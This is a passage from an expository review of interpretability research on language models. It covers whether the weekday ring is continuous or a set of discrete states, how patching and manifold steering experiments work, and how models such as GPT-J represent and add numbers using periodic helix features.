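| What they patched | Inside the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
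|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without its unread part | 14% | 128% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that doesn't reach later layers, and replacing the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the original preference. A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov et al. argue that the residual stream is less prone to this problem because everything the model computes at a position passes through it. Engels et al. and Feucht et al. both patched the residual stream.

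Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". (Geiger helped develop DAS and is also a senior author of *Arithmetic in the Wild*.) They point out that a good explanation can fail the test. In a toy network that copies its input to its output through a single unit, patching that unit is correct, yet removing the unread part cuts the effect by 80%. They also note that the suspicious MLP direction barely changed the model's answers, with an IIA of about 4%, compared with 70% for a residual-stream direction. They add that in a second experiment, on factual knowledge, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may have overfitted. That criticism doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

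In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare each patch learned by DAS with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have the opposite effect. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for DAS, keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours parts whose effects exceed that of the whole. In one small model, patching a DAS-learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole activation. Changing only the objective removed most of the excess.

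The ring replacement holds up well against these objections. Engels and colleagues fitted their probe to the positions of the days, not to the effect on the output, so the fitting did not favour a large effect. They also compared replacing the ring with replacing the whole activation, and the two had similar effects.

Feucht and colleagues trained DAS with cross-entropy, but whole-activation patching also supports part of their account. At layer 15, copying the whole activation at the last token transferred only the number of days in 81% of weekday pairs, and from about layer 18 it transferred the answer. It could not cleanly transfer only the starting day, because the number of days is already at the last token when the starting day arrives. The evidence for the starting day at that token therefore depends on DAS.

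The conclusion about addition doesn't depend on that step. The searches never trained on swaps between plain sums and calendar questions, so we wouldn't expect a pathway that existed only because of training to turn 6 + 8 into February. Removing neurons also lowers accuracy on ordinary questions, which would be hard to explain if the model didn't normally use them.

### Errors, and models not yet tested

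Wrong answers are weaker evidence against models using a circle than they first appear. On a ring, going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered every month question correctly when the sum stayed within the year, but only about two thirds of those that passed December, with offsets of up to twelve months. They take this as a sign that the model treats the calendar as having a start and an end.

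However, Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, measured 95% accuracy when they gave the same model the "calendar math" prompts and counted only its scores for the twelve months. Even if every error was on a question that passes December, the model would still have answered about 90% of those questions correctly. The difficulty with wrapping therefore depends heavily on the wording or the scoring.

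Mistral 7B's errors are just as ambiguous. In Engels and colleagues' results, it answered all seven "seven days from" questions wrong, although a full turn of the ring would lead back to the starting day. But 13 of its 18 weekday errors were exactly one day early, which a rotation that stopped slightly short could also produce.

Haim and McNamee also tested Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In all three models, shifting the activation at the starting month's token towards another month worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the activation at the last token towards another answer worked in the last third. Broadly, then, all three models use the month early and determine the answer late. The experiment used differences between centroids and didn't test the ring or base-10 addition, so a model using either method could have shown this pattern.

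The evidence for base-10 addition in calendar questions so far comes only from Llama 3.1 8B. It remains untested in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the two models in which Engels and colleagues moved the rings, and in Qwen 2.5 7B and much larger models. Feucht and colleagues left out questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are, and they did not work out how the model turns a sum of 14 into February. The ring of answers in layers 22 to 25 might play a part in that step.

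## Is the weekday ring continuous or seven separate points?

A curve fitted through the seven weekday centroids also passes through regions where nobody has observed an activation. Calling the curve a continuous manifold adds the claim that points in those regions mean something too. A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might represent midnight, for example, or uncertainty between the two days. Gupta and colleagues call this claim the continuous manifold assumption. They argue that to establish it, researchers need to show that the model produces in-between activations on ordinary input, and that these activations affect the output as an in-between value should.

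Whether the ring is continuous matters to anyone who wants to use such a curve to interpret or control a model. If the arcs between the days are empty, a researcher who places an activation there creates a state that the model never reaches by itself.

### Very early on Monday

Engels and colleagues acknowledged that their weekday activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between neighbouring corners. To look for in-between values, they gave Mistral 7B short phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the activations at layer 30 of 32 onto the plane in which the activations for the plain weekday names vary most. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the "very late" version lay closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. Engels and colleagues concluded that the ring reflects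 a continuous notion of time.

The shifts go in the expected directions, but the experiment didn't test whether phrases unrelated to time would also move the activations, or whether the model uses the shift. The "weekend" tokens found between Saturday and Sunday in Mistral 7B are not much better evidence, because a weekend is both days, not a moment between them.

### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested the ring by moving activations along it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They grouped the activations by correct answer, so their ring is made up of answer days rather than starting days. After reducing the activations to 64 principal components, they averaged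 each group and fitted a periodic cubic spline, a smooth closed curve that passes exactly through all seven averages.

They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. They described each output by eight probabilities, one for each weekday and one for all other tokens, and took the square root of each. The straight-line distance between two outputs is then proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The average outputs for the seven answers also form a loop in calendar order, because the model tends to give its leftover probability to the neighbouring days.

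The researchers then compared distances between activations with distances along the output curve. They did this for weekdays and months, and also for letters of the alphabet and people's ages, which have a start and an end. The table shows the correlations.

| Concept | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
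| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

For weekdays, these correlations are weak evidence about the arcs between days. Both curves pass through the same seven days in the same order, and the researchers took the extra points between days from the fitted curves, not from observed activations. Two loops with roughly even spacing would have a correlation close to 1 whatever the model did between the days.

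The steering experiments are more informative. To move an activation from one day to another, the usual method follows a straight line:

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

Manifold steering follows the fitted curve instead:

π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁)

Here t runs from 0 to 1, h₀ and h₁ are the centroids of the starting and target days, u₀ and u₁ are their positions along the curve, and s converts a position into a point in activation space. Straight-line steering averages the two centroids, while manifold steering averages their positions and uses s to find the activation at that point on the curve.

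Wurgaft and colleagues sampled 50 points along each path between every pair of days and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the ring from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, an effect they call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens unrelated to weekdays together had more probability than any single day. Steering along the ring also kept the outputs closer to the fitted output curve. The total distance from that curve was 0.34 along the ring and 0.93 along straight lines for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months.

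Manifold steering changed only the 64 principal components of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation. Some of the gap between the two methods may come from this difference rather than from their routes.

The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting path bent towards the ring. Its R² against the curved route was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for a straight line.

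So the calendar order of the ring affects the output, at least near the end of the network. But the output curve, like the ring, is a spline through seven averages. The model can stay close to it between Tuesday and Wednesday by splitting the probability between the two days, without representing anything between them. Suppose the logit for Tuesday starts 4 above the logit for Wednesday and falls steadily until it is 4 below. If we ignore the other days, the probability of Tuesday goes smoothly from 98% through 50% to 2%. Two separate states with a path drawn between them would produce the same smooth change. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company that published the code, describes seven clusters with a path fitted through them.

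### Seven flat regions

Gupta and colleagues moved the intervention to the start of the network. Their method relies on activation plateaus. When a researcher gradually changes one text's activation into another's, the effect on later layers can be minimal for most of the way and then very sudden, as described in Shinkle and Heimersheim's *Activation Plateaus* (2025). Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that the residual stream of a trained transformer divides into stable regions, within which small changes barely affect the output. The boundaries between the regions sharpen with training and with model size, and randomly initialised models have no such regions. (Heimersheim is also an author of this paper and of the weekday study.)

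Activations from ordinary text tend to lie inside the flat regions. If the model used the whole ring, we might expect the ring to be about equally flat all the way round, but if the model used only seven states, the ring should be flat near each day and steep in between.

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a spline through the seven centroids, but they did so at the weekday token in layer 2. They shifted the activation there and measured the effect at the final full stop. They avoided arithmetic questions in their main experiment because a prompt that requires a weekday as the next word might itself split the result into seven distinct outcomes. Weekday names received 74% of the probability after the arithmetic questions and 2% after the ordinary sentences.

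When the researchers moved the activation around the ring in equal steps, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. This difference grew from layer to layer.

They also measured sensitivity at individual points by computing the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that shows how each number in a late activation responds to a tiny change in each number of the layer-2 activation. Its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) combines the sensitivity to changes in every direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the norm had seven minima around the ring, one at each day. The flat regions also extended towards the centre and beyond the ring, like the spokes of a wheel.

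The size of the effect depends greatly on the direction of the change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the late activation was at points between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction outside the ring's subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
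| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large differences all occur for movement along the ring, which changes one day into another. The difference in other directions is modest in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and absent in GPT-2 XL. The evidence therefore supports the staircase much better than it supports the idea that activations between the days are abnormal for the model in every respect.

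Weekday names in the vocabulary account for part of the pattern. Moving around the ring strongly changes the logits of these names, even when their probabilities are tiny. Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output and repeated the measurement. The overall signal became much smaller, but seven peaks remained. Random sets of 14 tokens followed the same seven-peak pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were not weekday names.

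*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies the flat regions as a form of error correction, in which later layers undo small disturbances. Gupta and colleagues say that the cause of these regions is still unsettled, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model produces by itself. Another spline through the same centroids would cross different regions between the days, so some of the extra sensitivity could come from their choice of curve. They point out that this would be a problem for anyone who interprets a fitted curve.

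### Smooth at layer 28, stepped at layer 2

The two steering results come from different places in the network, so they need not conflict. Gupta and colleagues repeated their measurements on the arithmetic questions used by Wurgaft and colleagues. They again got a staircase when they steered the weekday token at layer 2, but the change was smooth when they steered the last token at layer 28.

Only a few layers follow layer 28, and they convert a change in the activation fairly directly into a change in the logits. A change at layer 2 passes through many more layers, which can suppress small deviations from a day's point and amplify differences between days. Steering could therefore be smooth near the output even if the early representation has only seven states.

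The experiments also steer different quantities. Changing the weekday token changes the day in the question, while changing the last token at layer 28 changes the answer. Steering the weekday token gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but the success rate fell to zero by layer 22. Steering the last token never worked before layer 18, but its success rate reached 83% at layer 31. This fits the earlier finding that the model copies the starting day to the last token in the middle layers.

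Neither layer 2 nor layer 28 is ideal for finding a continuous quantity. At layer 2, the activation is still close to the token's embedding, and the model has only seven embeddings for the seven weekday names. At layer 28, the model is close to outputting one of seven answers. Steering alone therefore can't show whether the ring is continuous, and we also need to know whether any input produces an activation between the days.

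### What could lie between Tuesday and Wednesday?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether time of day moves activations along the weekday ring. They used sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." and recorded the activation at the weekday token in Llama 3.1 8B. When they averaged the activations for each hour, 99.8% of the variation among those averages lay outside the weekday plane.

Within the plane, they did find the shifts that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early times closer to the day before and late times closer to the day after. The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the angle tracked time continuously, midnight would lie halfway between two days, roughly 26° from each. Phrases such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size, so a small movement around the ring may have nothing to do with time.

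To test whether the model uses these shifts, the researchers used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and computed the model's average predicted hour. They steered the activation at the weekday token in every layer from 2 to 28. Moving it up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. They then made a change of the same size in the direction that separates "late" from "early" phrases, after removing the part of that direction that runs along the ring. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore uses information about the time of day at the weekday token, but that information isn't in the position around the ring. This is the strongest evidence against the interpretation of Engels and colleagues, although they worked with Mistral 7B and the steering test used Llama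 3.1 8B.

Points between two days on the ring might also represent uncertainty about which day it is. In manifold steering, probability shifts smoothly from one day to the next, which might seem to support this idea. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." They varied the adverbs in five steps, from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to the reverse, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the final full stop.

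As the sentence became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the ring along one day's spoke. When the sentence was evenly split between two days, the activation was on average 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence named one day with certainty. For days two apart, its distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke instead. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave the same pattern.

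Averaging activations split between two spokes would give a point between them, so Gupta and colleagues separated the two groups before averaging. But the groups separated cleanly only for days two or three apart. The spokes for neighbouring days are too close together, so the experiment is least conclusive for the arcs between those days, which are the ones in question.

Wurgaft and colleagues found something similar in a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. They made the arithmetic harder by asking about up to 20 days ahead, which made the model less certain of its answers. The activations for each number of days added formed a separate ring, and together the rings formed a curved cylinder. Steering around a ring still moved the output through the days in order, but the probability was spread more widely across the days on rings for larger numbers of days added. Here too, the uncertainty corresponds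 to a direction other than the one around the ring.

Neither candidate covers everything that might lie between two days, so Gupta and colleagues also searched ordinary text. They took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt is 16 tokens long and ends in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the other 32,799.

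At first, the activations seemed to fill the arcs between the days. An activation typically lay 0.65 of the ring's radius from its day's average, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. To test whether this scatter depended on the day, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six weekdays, then subtracted the average of the seven versions from each. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring.

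This is good evidence that earlier context doesn't move one day's activation partway toward another's. It doesn't rule out every in-between value, however, because this kind of model processes text from left to right. In "Tuesday at midnight", the time comes after the weekday token and can't affect that token's activation. The excerpts also all end in the name of a day, so they leave out words such as "weekend" that might fall elsewhere on the ring.

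### What a truly continuous concept could show

Gupta and colleagues object to treating the arcs between days as meaningful. They don't dispute that the days lie in a circle in calendar order, an arrangement that can arise from correlations in the training data. In Llama 3.1 8B, the evidence favours seven states in a circular order, with other information in other directions. But weekdays are discrete, so this result may not apply to concepts that vary continuously.

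Wurgaft and colleagues studied one continuous quantity, though not in a language model. They trained a small network to predict video frames of a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The car can be anywhere along the slope, so they could record activations across all positions and fit the curve through 100 closely spaced averages. Steering along this curve moved the car smoothly up the hill in the predicted frames, whereas with straight-line steering the car became blurred or ambiguously placed and then jumped to its destination. Here the points between the start and the end correspond to positions the network had seen.

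Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a next test. Modell and colleagues already plot colour names as an example of a representation manifold, but a text prompt can only supply the names that people use. Models that also take images allow a finer test, because a researcher can show them any hue. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 hues spaced evenly around the colour wheel. The average activations formed a closed but uneven loop, with the hues that English speakers call green bunched tightly together. The three models they studied had nearly the same geometry.

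The bunching suggests something between a uniform ring and a set of separate points, and it seems to affect the output. When the researchers asked the models which of several coloured squares was most similar to a target, the similarity between activations predicted the models' confidence better (correlations of 0.78 to 0.84) than distance on the colour wheel did (0.60 to 0.66).

Savietto and colleagues also made a model report a different colour by swapping one colour's direction for another's, succeeding 85% to 96% of the time on photographs. But they steered only between six named colours and did not test the hues in between. A direct test of continuity would fit a curve through some of the hues, check whether the others fall on it, and then steer gradually from green to blue in an early layer. If the model uses the whole loop, its similarity judgements should pass through turquoise at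 a steady rate, and its sensitivity should be fairly even along the way. If the model uses a few named categories, its judgements should stay nearly constant around green and around blue and change suddenly between them, as for the weekdays.

Models trained only on text are less suitable for this. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared activations for colour descriptions with CIE-LAB, a colour space in which distances approximate the differences that people see. It tested five text-only models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and one that also takes images. The match was weak, with scores of roughly 0 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. It was best in the early to middle layers and faded towards the output. If steering along a colour curve in such a model produced steps, the cause might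 be a poor representation of colour rather than a division of colour into separate states.

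## What is the number helix, and do models add with it?

Llama 3.1 8B answers many calendar questions by first adding ordinary numbers, but this does not explain how it adds them. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models represent whole numbers as points on a helix and add two of them by rotation, much as a clock's hour hand moves from 10 to 1 when three hours pass.

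There is good evidence that several models represent numbers partly by periodic components and use these components when they add. The evidence that they add by rotation is weaker, because nobody has isolated the step that would combine the helices of the two numbers. On a rival account, the neurons involved apply many separate rules of thumb. More recently, Kumar and colleagues found that most of the shapes they could test during arithmetic were inherited from related quantities.

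### Circles in networks that only add

Researchers first found circles for numbers in small networks trained only on modular (wrap-around) addition. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) applied PCA to the number embeddings of such a network during training. A circle appeared at about the time the network began to solve problems outside its training set.

They explained why an orderly arrangement helps with ordinary addition, a simpler case. Suppose a network adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the total to a decoder. If the embeddings are evenly spaced along a line, 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 produce the same total, so a decoder that has learned one answer gets the other right too.

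Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer uses its circles. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs, and its method has three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113. The network uses five values of k, so every number has a position on five circles.
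2. The attention and MLP layers combine these values into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)) and add up the results from the five circles.

The cosine in step 3 equals 1 when c is the right answer. One circle is not enough, because some wrong answers score almost as well. On the circle with k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. But the same answer scores poorly on two of the other circles, and if all five count equally, its total is only about 1.4 out of 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its performance improved slightly.

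Two networks can have the same circles and still add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the method above the Clock and reported a second one, the Pizza, in similar networks. The Pizza averages the positions of a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. The averages of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the point is closest to.

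This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the average of 1 and 7 and the average of 2 and 8 are both at the centre. The confidence of a network that uses the Pizza method therefore depends on how far apart a and b are. Zhong and colleagues tested this in a network whose attention could not vary with the input. When they isolated each of its three main circles in turn, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula for about 75%.

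### Waves in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found periodic components in the way GPT-2 XL adds, even though sums don't usually wrap around in the ordinary text from which language models learn about numbers. They fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it then answered 99.7% of new problems correctly. They measured how much each attention and MLP layer raised or lowered the logit of every number from 0 to 520, and used a Fourier transform to split each pattern into waves of different periods.

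The short waves narrow down the last digit and the long ones give the approximate size. For 15 + 93, for example, one MLP layer raised the logits of all even numbers, while most MLP layers favoured numbers close to 108. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Any quantity that depends only on a number's last digit is a constant plus waves with periods 2, 2.5, 3⅓, 5 and 10, so the strongest short waves matched all of these periods but 3⅓.

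Zhou and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these waves by filtering them out of the layers' outputs. Removing the long waves from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 36%, with many answers off by 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut it to 78%, and the wrong answers were usually off by less than 6. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers or the long waves from the attention layers had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 98% and 99% respectively.

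The number embeddings of other pretrained models contain waves with similar periods. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from scratch, it reached 54% accuracy. It reached 100% when they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept them fixed. Pretrained embeddings contain more than these waves, however, so the experiment doesn't show that the waves alone caused the improvement.

### One straight line and four circles

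Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J (6B), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning them. All three models represent each whole number from 0 to 361 as a single token. The researchers gave GPT-J one number at a time and recorded the residual stream after its first layer.

For the numbers 0 to 99, the first principal component was close to a straight line. With three-digit numbers included, the line broke sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents longer numbers differently. The rest of the study therefore used only pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. A Fourier transform over the longer range showed clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the peak at 2 appeared with 360 numbers and not with 361. Later tests gave better evidence for period 2, since including it improved the patching results and many neurons responded to it.

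They combined the line and the circles in one formula:

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the model's activation for the number a. B(a) contains nine basis functions, one for the straight line and two for each of the four circles. Each of the nine columns of the matrix C is a direction in activation space. The researchers estimated C separately at every layer by linear regression, after reducing the activations to 100 principal components. Only eight of the nine functions contribute, because sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a.

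With one circle, the formula describes an ordinary helix, which turns around its axis as it advances along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark use four circles that share one axis, and they call the resulting shape, which needs up to nine dimensions, a generalised helix. They chose the period of 100 partly because that component was strong and partly because people count in tens, so the formula depends on an assumption about our number system as well as on measurement.

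### Adding 27 and 58 on four dials

On the Clock account, a model adds two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. This is how it would work for 27 + 58:

| Period | Angle for 27 | Angle for 58 | Total | What the total gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 216° | 360°, or 0° | the answer is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, or 180° | the last digit is 5 |
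| 100 | 97.2° | 208.8° | 306° | the answer is 85 |

The period-100 dial would be enough for sums up to 99 if the model could read it perfectly, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so an error of 2° would turn 85 into 84 or 86. On the period-10 dial, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so the last digit stays correct unless the error exceeds 18°. For sums above 99, the model needs something else, such as the straight component, because 25 and 125 have the same position on all four dials.

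Error tolerance may also explain why a model would use circles when a line seems simpler. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and got an R² of 0.997. They then added pairs of numbers along this line and took the nearest number as the answer. For sums below 100, this method was right less than 20% of the time, whereas GPT-J is right more than 80% of the time. They describe the test as preliminary, but it shows how precise a line must be for exact addition.

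Adding angles is harder for a network than it sounds, because the network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself. The position of the sum follows from the angle-addition identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Every term on the right multiplies a number that depends on a by one that depends on b. The residual stream only adds vectors, and adding the vectors for a and b gives the wrong angle. On the period-10 dial, the vectors for 27 and 58 point to 252° and 288°, and their sum points to 270°, halfway between them. The correct angle is twice that, 540°, or 180° after a full turn. Some nonlinear part of the network therefore has to multiply, or do something equivalent.

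Attention can compute products, and it helped do so in the small networks. In the language models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLP layers do most of the computation. Llama's MLP neurons multiply two readings of the activation directly. GPT-J's neurons each apply a fixed nonlinear function to a single reading, but several together can approximate a product. For example, xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, so neurons that respond roughly to the squares of x + y and x − y would be enough.

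### Replacing a number with its place on the helix

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran each model on a sum such as 31 + 58 and replaced the activation at the first number with the fitted helix point for 27. If the helix contains the information about 27 that the model needs for addition, the logit of 85 should rise. They compared this effect with the effects of patching in the whole activation for 27 and three other reconstructions of it: the top nine principal components, the four circles without the line, and a ninth-degree polynomial.

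They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table shows the average rise in the right answer's logit in GPT-J, at the layer where each method worked best.

| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
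| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the whole activation, while the polynomial, with just as many basis functions, had 37%. The circles alone did almost as well as the full helix, so most of what the model needs for addition seems to be in the periodic part.

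The helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation x − a = 0. The equation is the most informative of these because the model only has to repeat the number it was given, yet the helix recovered only about two thirds of the effect. GPT-J's activations must therefore contain information about a number that the helix formula leaves out.

Several checks make the addition result more convincing. The helix still worked when the researchers fitted it to 80% of the numbers and tested it on the other 20%. When they assigned the numbers to positions in random order, the fitted helix had no effect. Similar patches worked in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the helix's dimensions from GPT-J's activations harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation.

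They also tested whether the curve is continuous by fitting a period-100 helix to all the numbers that don't end in 3, then checking where 3, 13, 23 and so on would fall. These numbers landed roughly where they should. For example, 93 fell between 89 and 95. This is better evidence of a smooth curve than there is for the weekdays, because the tested numbers weren't used in the fit. But the test covers only whole numbers, so it doesn't show what the model would do with a point halfway between 92 and 93.

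These patches change one input before the model combines it with the other, as moving a weekday around its ring does, so they would work under any method of addition. The model computes the answer at the last token, so we have to look there to find out whether it adds by rotation.

### From two helices to one

At the last token, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix for the sum, with a + b in place of a. In some of GPT-J's layers, patching in this nine-function fit worked better than patching in the top 27 principal components. They then traced which parts of GPT-J contribute to the helix for the sum.

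Attention mainly moves information. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, the separate units within its attention layers, 20 account for 84% of the heads' total effect. Eleven of these 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Five, mostly in layers 24 to 26, pass the helix for a + b on to the output. The other four, in layers 15 to 18, handle all three helices and may help build the helix for a + b.

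The MLP layers do more of the computing. In layers 14 to 18, the most important neurons respond mainly to the helices for a and b, and the layers' outputs fit the helix for a + b increasingly well. From layer 19 onwards, the important neurons respond mainly to a + b, and more of the MLP output directly raises the answer's logit. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues found that the attention layers were mainly responsible for the last digit in the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL.

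About 1% of GPT-J's neurons are enough to answer 80% of the prompts when the others are fixed at their average values. The inputs to these neurons rise and fall with a, b and a + b, mostly with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When the researchers replaced the real inputs with waves fitted to them, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

So GPT-J has periodic representations of both numbers before layers 14 to 18 and of their sum afterwards. How it computes the sum is still unclear. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that it uses the angle-addition identities, but they could not isolate this computation. A Pizza-like method could also turn the same two helices into the same third one. One way to distinguish the two methods would be to test whether the model's confidence depends on the distance between a and b on each dial, as Zhong and colleagues did for small networks.

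Different models may also add in different ways. The helix for the sum fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J and Pythia, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama probably uses a modified method, perhaps because of its different MLP design. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma 2 9B, need further steps to put the digits together. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how models learn numbers, found that networks trained from scratch to add single-token numbers can arrive at several different strategies, and that the representation they learn depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

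### Errors of exactly ten

A model that computes the last digit of a sum separately from its approximate size should often get the last digit right even when the answer is wrong. GPT-J does, as 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low and 27.9% are exactly 10 too high.

Kantamneni and Tegmark trace GPT-J's off-by-10 errors to the final step. The model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so answers that are off by 10 also score highly. The logits also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common than high ones. A failure to carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but such errors should then be more common when the last digits of a and b add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference.

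Multiplication errors are a weaker hint of the same kind. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) studied small models and found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit has the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. This would make sense if the model stored parity separately from the exact digit, as a circle with period 2 would. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models tested. The study did not examine activations.

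### A clock or a bag of rules?

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B along with Llama 3 8B and 70B. They argue that each model does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the logits of suitable answers.

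One neuron in Llama 3 8B, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or is in a certain range. The problem 226 − 68 fits several of these patterns, and the neurons' small contributions add up to raise the logit of 158.

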